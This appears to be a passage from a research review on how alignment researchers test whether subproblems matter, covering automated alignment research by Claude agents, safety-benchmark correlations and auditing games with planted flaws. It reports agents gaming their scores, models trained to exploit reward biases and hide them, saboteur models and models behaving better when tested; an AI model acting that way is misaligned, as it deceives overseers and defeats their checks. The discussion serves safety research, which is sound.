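In 2025 Wentworth made the related argument that fields have a few big central problems, and that progress on small subproblems within one approach seldom carries over to the approach that finally solves them. A critic replied that many fields, including medicine and computer chess, advance mostly through small improvements that people can combine. In AI, better training data usually helps regardless of the network's design. Wentworth answered that such fields have already solved their central problems, so only the small ones remain. The critic pointed out that many people in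 deep learning hadn't noticed when their field solved its central problems, so alignment researchers might not notice either.

The history of machine translation partly supports both sides. When neural networks replaced phrase-based systems, years of work on reordering rules and phrase tables lost most of its value, but the collections of translated text and the test sets remained useful.

The same disagreement came up when DeepMind's team published its new approach in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. In the discussion that followed, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to asking in advance how a project will pay off. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Others replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that researchers can greatly reduce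 the risk from AI without "solving" alignment. Ngo's examples are also all successes, and curiosity must have led many other people to theories that went nowhere.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Sutton's account of AI research suggests that general methods that improve with more computation will overtake hand-made solutions in alignment too. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, though the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. A more ambitious hope is that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves.

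Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that people don't have to do it directly. They only have to build a model that they have reason to trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are. If humans could have solved the problem, he argues, such a model can too. By early 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of model behaviour. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

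The first strong evidence came in April 2026, from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

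where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and *s* is its accuracy when it has only the weak model's help. If these are 60, 80 and 75 percent, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They also did better without a fixed research procedure, which fits Sutton's view that structure built in by humans eventually hinders progress.

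The result is less impressive outside the original setting. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on coding. One of the top ideas improved a production model's score by half a point when the researchers tried it, which was within the noise. The agents also gamed the score in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested agents on ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and reward gaming. The agents proposed and tested ways to train small open models. On all ten problems, their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking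 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

Agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. If that holds up, human judgment about which method to try adds little once there is a good way to score the results. But the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

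*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK institute, makes the most detailed case against relying on such research. It argues that honest mistakes could cause a disaster even without deliberate sabotage by AI systems. Someone eventually has to judge whether all the evidence shows that the next model is safe. This task has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in it. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people overlook.

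Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that many studies share. Suppose a model initially seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each provide two-to-one evidence that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and they provide no evidence if it is wrong. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 0.9 × 0.1 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent, or 5 percent, which is fifty times as high. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

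Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress. But he thinks researchers can work around the difficulty by having agents try many things, filter the results and replicate the interesting ones. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied that research involves judgment calls at every stage, down to which results to plot, so people can't isolate and check each one. Replication also helps less if the same model makes the same mistake each time.

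Joe Carlsmith takes an intermediate position in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, which makes up much of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science. He worries more about work that resembles philosophy or forecasting. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has missed a key idea, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing.

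### How alignment differs from the earlier cases

Google's neural translation system won because bilingual readers rated its output higher, so nobody first had to settle whether translation needs a parser. BLEU was a flawed score, but people could always judge the translations by reading them. Alignment has no agreed score for the end task. Leike's team relies mainly on an AI agent that puts a model in tempting situations and another that grades its behaviour, a measure he calls very imperfect. Sonnet 4.5's score of zero on Anthropic's tests shows the difficulty, because a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with translation systems.

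A flawed score does more damage once developers train on it, because models learn to game it. Chen and colleagues had some success against this by scoring each method on three to five benchmarks and setting the total to zero if it failed any of them. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several benchmarks therefore helps, but only against problems that somebody has thought to measure.

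Some mistakes may also be impossible to correct. Charlie Griffin of the UK institute explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that developers can test an AI's ability to make money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and learn from its losses. Testing alignment as directly would mean releasing a superintelligent system and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on safer, less direct tests. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about science in general. Physicists were wrong about the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light, but experiments eventually corrected them.

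A reader of Griffin's post objected that AI has improved rapidly but continuously, and that the gaps between successive models are getting smaller. If so, researchers might discover most problems in a model only slightly less capable than the dangerous one. Experience so far partly supports this, since people could investigate even the attack on Hugging Face. But at some point models will do work that people can't evaluate, even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Leike agrees that current methods depend heavily on people being able to read and understand what models produce.

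People may also want to understand a system whether or not that improves its performance. Amodei cites assessments where the law requires an explanation for each decision. Without the component that produces the explanations, the decisions might be just as accurate, and an ablation that measured only accuracy would wrongly show that the component was useless. Waymo's separate layer for checking a car's planned path has a similar purpose. But these examples don't establish that people need to reverse-engineer a whole network. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that short explanations leave out unusual cases, a readable explanation could even give false assurance.

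### Which steps of the argument survive

Theory-based choices still deserve low confidence despite all of these differences, which if anything strengthen that conclusion. Language researchers held on to mistaken choices for decades even though they had feedback from test sets, users and rival systems, and alignment researchers get less feedback of this kind.

Alignment researchers may still have good reason to work on subproblems whose importance they can't demonstrate. Unnecessary work on parsing used up money and years of people's careers, but it left nobody worse off once a better translation system arrived. Neglecting a problem that turns out to be essential for controlling a superintelligence could do permanent harm. A subproblem with only a 10 percent chance of being essential may therefore be worth a lot of work, particularly if there would be no time to start later. This is a reason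 to spread effort over several approaches, including some that Wentworth would call hard, but it doesn't support any particular hard problem, because the case for each one also depends on a theory.

The prediction that general methods will win only partly applies to alignment. In speech, translation and vision, these methods won by training on examples of the end task, or on so much text that the needed abilities came with it, and people could check the results. Alignment is now in a similar position for failures that researchers can measure well, and the agents of Chen and colleagues are early evidence that hand-made solutions to such failures will lose their advantage. Researchers don't know whether more computation also improves an AI's judgment about unmeasured dangers. One way to test this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest, is to give AI systems research questions that people answered only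 after the systems' training data ended, and see how often the systems judge correctly.

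## How to test whether a subproblem matters

Carpuat and Wu cast serious doubt on the value of word-sense disambiguation with only 175 test sentences, but researchers had already worked on it for decades. Alignment researchers could run similar checks before committing years to a subproblem. All of these checks can mislead, so researchers would benefit from knowing how before relying on them.

### Writing a claim that could be false

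The claim that understanding a model's internals will help make it safe is compatible with almost any result, because it doesn't specify how much help to expect or when. A testable version includes the system, the end task, the size of the gain and a date. For example, researchers might predict that by the end of next year, auditors with a certain interpretability tool will find the hidden flaw in 55 percent of a set of test models, while equally skilled auditors without it will find 40 percent. To write this prediction, they have to turn their reasons for choosing the subproblem into something they can test and decide what result would change their minds. They have to predict that solving the subproblem will help progress, not that it is necessary, because experiments can't show that it is necessary.

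A precise claim can still be about the wrong thing. Lenat predicted how many facts Cyc would need before manual work could end, but people were still entering axioms after Cyc passed that number. Researchers may also choose a threshold they already expect to pass. One way to avoid this is to agree on the claim with a sceptic beforehand.

### Measuring the headroom

The headroom is the most that a perfect solution to a subproblem could add to the present system. An oracle test measures it:

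headroom = (score with perfect answers) − (score with no answers)

In one invented example, auditors find the flaw in 40 percent of models without a tool, 46 percent with the current tool, and 48 percent when given perfect answers to the question the tool tries to answer. The headroom is 8 points, and the tool already supplies 6, so at most 2 remain. In a second invented example, the scores are 40, 44 and 85 percent, so the headroom is 45 points and 41 remain. A table of current gains would rank the second tool lower, but the problem it addresses is much more worth working on.

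A large gain from perfect answers to a subproblem can be misleading if those answers nearly give away the end result. An auditor given a correct list of every lie a model has told has little auditing left to do. The test then shows only that the subproblem is about as hard as the whole task. Testing one subproblem at a time can also understate its importance if the system needs answers to two at once. Suppose perfect answers to one subproblem raise the score from 40 to 42 percent, perfect answers to another raise it to 43, and both together raise it to 80. Each would seem unimportant when tested separately.

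Often nobody has the perfect answers, which is why Carpuat and Wu couldn't run their oracle test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model with a weak one's help, avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks with known answers. It scored each method by the share of the headroom the method recovered. That share doesn't show how large the headroom was, and recovering 97 percent of 2 points adds less than recovering 20 percent of 40 points.

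### Comparing with the cheapest alternative

A component can improve a system and still be a waste of effort if something simpler would have worked as well. Researchers should also measure how much it improves on the simplest plausible method, using the same data and tuning both equally carefully. Glavaš and Vulić did this when they trained a model on treebank sentences without the parse trees, which produced most of the benefit they had seen from parsing.

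A weak baseline can account for an entire reported gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Most developers used AdamW, but a series of papers had reported that alternatives trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many of those papers ran AdamW with settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing one setting, the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Once the researchers had tuned every optimizer separately, none of the ten alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

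Giving every method identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. The Lion optimizer, for example, worked best when weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, was about six times as high as AdamW's best value.

Comparing a new method with a simple baseline is biased against the new method, because the baseline has often had years of refinement. On Google's voice searches, direct speech recognisers were clearly worse than phoneme-based ones in 2015 but better two years later. A method that loses to a baseline may still win later, so the loss is a good reason to ask what would have to change for that to happen.

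### Repeating the comparison at several scales

The optimizer study also shows why testing at one scale is not enough. Measured by the training text needed to reach a given level of performance, the fastest alternatives were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with about 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Running the comparison at three or more sizes lets researchers see whether the advantage shrinks as models grow, which would be a warning that the component may be a temporary aid.

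The gain from the Claude agents' best method fell more sharply. The method closed nearly the whole gap on small models but produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea on Sonnet 4 and scored it in a simple way.

It's risky to extend such a curve beyond the measurements. A model with 1.2 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the optimizers' advantage might level off at 1.1 rather than disappear. The Chinese lab Moonshot trained its much larger Kimi K2 with a variant of one of them, Muon, and even a 9 percent saving is valuable in an expensive training run. Scale also includes the amount of training text. Muon was the best choice with ordinary amounts, but two other optimizers did better when models trained on eight times the standard amount for their size. The advantage of a tool that only a capable model can use well might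 even grow with scale, and researchers relying on small-scale tests would then reject it too early.

### Checking whether general progress solves the problem anyway

Researchers can also test whether a problem shrinks as models become more capable, even if nobody works on it. For this by-product test, they collect many existing models' scores on general ability and on the subproblem, then calculate the correlation between the two.

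Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for benchmarks that were supposed to measure AI safety. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models and 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is the benchmark's weight, the model's general capability is

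*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the scores. The researchers oriented all the safety scores so that higher meant safer. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

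| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on oversight | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2 |
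| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the mathematics sections of two American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5 percent. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues drew on Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" to recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

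The result can depend on the choice of score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 90 percent of the time when it claims to be 90 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and it had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent. A researcher using the Brier score would have concluded that calibration was improving by itself.

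Correlations across models don't show what caused the improvement. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so their models would score higher on both capability and safety. This probably explains some of the correlation but not all of it, since the correlation was still 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 percent for MT-Bench in models that had not yet been trained to chat. A correlation between rankings also can't show whether a problem is shrinking fast enough, or whether its rare and dangerous cases are becoming less common too. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

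Another response is to keep a correlated benchmark but use it only to compare the same model with and without a safety method. Ren and colleagues object that researchers have tended to stop following such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a fair concern about how researchers publicize results, but someone deciding whether a method works should still make the comparison.

Ren and colleagues' harshest conclusion, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research, goes beyond their evidence. The table shows that models got better at recognising moral considerations but more prone to flattery, which is roughly the gap between knowing and caring that Yudkowsky and Bensinger had stressed on theoretical grounds. The results also describe the models of early 2024. Ren and colleagues suspected that some benchmarks had measured something distinct in earlier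 models but no longer did, so the test needs repeating with each generation.

Later papers have extended this scrutiny. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argued that their designers overlook decades of safety engineering. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used *Safetywashing* as a model for examining a different kind of inflated claim, about what AI systems can do.

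### Planting a flaw for others to find

Most of these checks require a score on the end task, and alignment has no such score. As a partial substitute, researchers have trained a model to have a particular flaw and asked people who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers know the flaw, so they can score what those people find.

In March 2025, Anthropic tested whether teams could discover a hidden objective in a version of Claude, as reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Anthropic invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and taught the model about them. One bias was to favor recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate didn't belong in them. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams received the model's parameters and samples of its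 training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. A fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. One technique that worked was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing as the assistant.

The exercise suggests that access matters a great deal. But it involved only four teams and one model, and the successful teams all had both the parameters and the data, so it can't show which tools made the difference. People also can't play twice, because they know the answer after the first game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42 percent. Since agents can start afresh each time, researchers can now measure what a tool adds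 by running them with and without it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AuditBench* to compare 12 tools with ordinary chat. They planted 14 flaws, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods of teaching the behaviour and two methods of teaching the model not to confess, and trained one model for each combination of flaw and methods, making 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses at the flaw. It succeeded if any guess was right.

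With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many different pieces of text for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed the model's internal states did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

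One result shows why a method should be compared with the simplest alternative. An agent discovered that a model was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with prompts from a helper model.

But a low score may be the auditor's fault. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contest formats, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the audits, and a better auditor might get more out of the same tools.

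The exercise also can't measure false alarms if every test model has a flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) therefore mixed two harmless models with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. This was a fairly easy test because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

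### Planted flaws and natural ones

Auditing games are useful for choosing subproblems only if planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by themselves, and there is now good reason to doubt that they do. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models in different ways to have the same harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that the different versions of a quirk showed up about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.

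The oracle led to the right answer 41.1 percent of the time when training had planted the quirk directly, but 16.3 percent of the time when a model had learned it from another model's answers. Quirks were also usually harder to find when the researchers mixed them into one of the model's original training stages, which is probably closer to how a natural flaw would develop. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's success with one kind of planted flaw is a poor guide to its success with another, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many ways.

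Some planted flaws are also fairly weak. *AuditBench* includes smaller versions of its models, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them using conditions fixed in advance. A model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original model, even allowing for chance. Only seven passed. When a flaw hardly ever appears, an auditor's failure to find it is little evidence about the tool.

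Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, they gave Google's Gemma model a program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Calling `randomNum(10, 2)` adds 2 to a random number from 0 to 9, so the result ranges from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

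Researchers collected many cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes internal states in plain English. All three kinds of tool had helped in games with planted flaws, but none improved the predictions here, whichever of three companies the agent came from.

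Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves an out-of-place concept in the model's internal states, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for that concept. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the tools seldom connected it to the behaviour. One tool's output included a statement of the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered.

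This is strong evidence against using results from auditing games to rank these tools, but weaker evidence against the tools themselves. The agents could read internal states but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done. If the effects of some changes were unpredictable without trying them, even a perfect tool may not have improved the predictions much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats getting clear gains from such tools as an open challenge.

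### Bets that early tests can't judge

Some good ideas would have failed all of these tests at first. Next-word prediction is one example, because for decades large improvements in it brought only small improvements in speech recognition. Researchers can't apply most of the tests to a theory of ideal agents, because there is no component to remove and no correct answer to supply. If they dropped everything that brought no measurable gain, they would repeat the field's mistake of neglecting problems that later prove central.

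The usual answer is a portfolio, in which most of the effort goes to work that passes the checks and some goes to long-range ideas that can't yet pass them. Its value depends on how different the projects are. Suppose ten projects each have a 10 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Now suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 20 percent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the probability of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45 percent. Ten versions of a popular idea are therefore less likely to produce a success than ten independent projects, even if each version is as promising as any alternative.

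Anthropic's experiment with nine agents provides a little evidence that variety helps. Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. But the agents could use a score to see which ideas worked, and there is no such score for long-range theory.

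A portfolio also protects against only one mistake, choosing the wrong route to a goal. If making AI safe requires solving several separate problems, one success among ten projects won't be enough, and funders have to make sure somebody is working on each one.

The argument for long-range bets is easy to abuse, because supporters of any failing project can call it a long-range bet. Cyc lasted about forty years on the promise of a threshold it never reached. Funders can limit this abuse by deciding beforehand how much to spend and what results they expect by a certain date. For theoretical work, the expected result might be a solution to a problem the researchers named at the start. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty would have passed this test, since MIRI listed the problem in 2014 and had an answer two years later. But passing would have shown only that the theory was advancing, not whether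 an aligned AI needs it.
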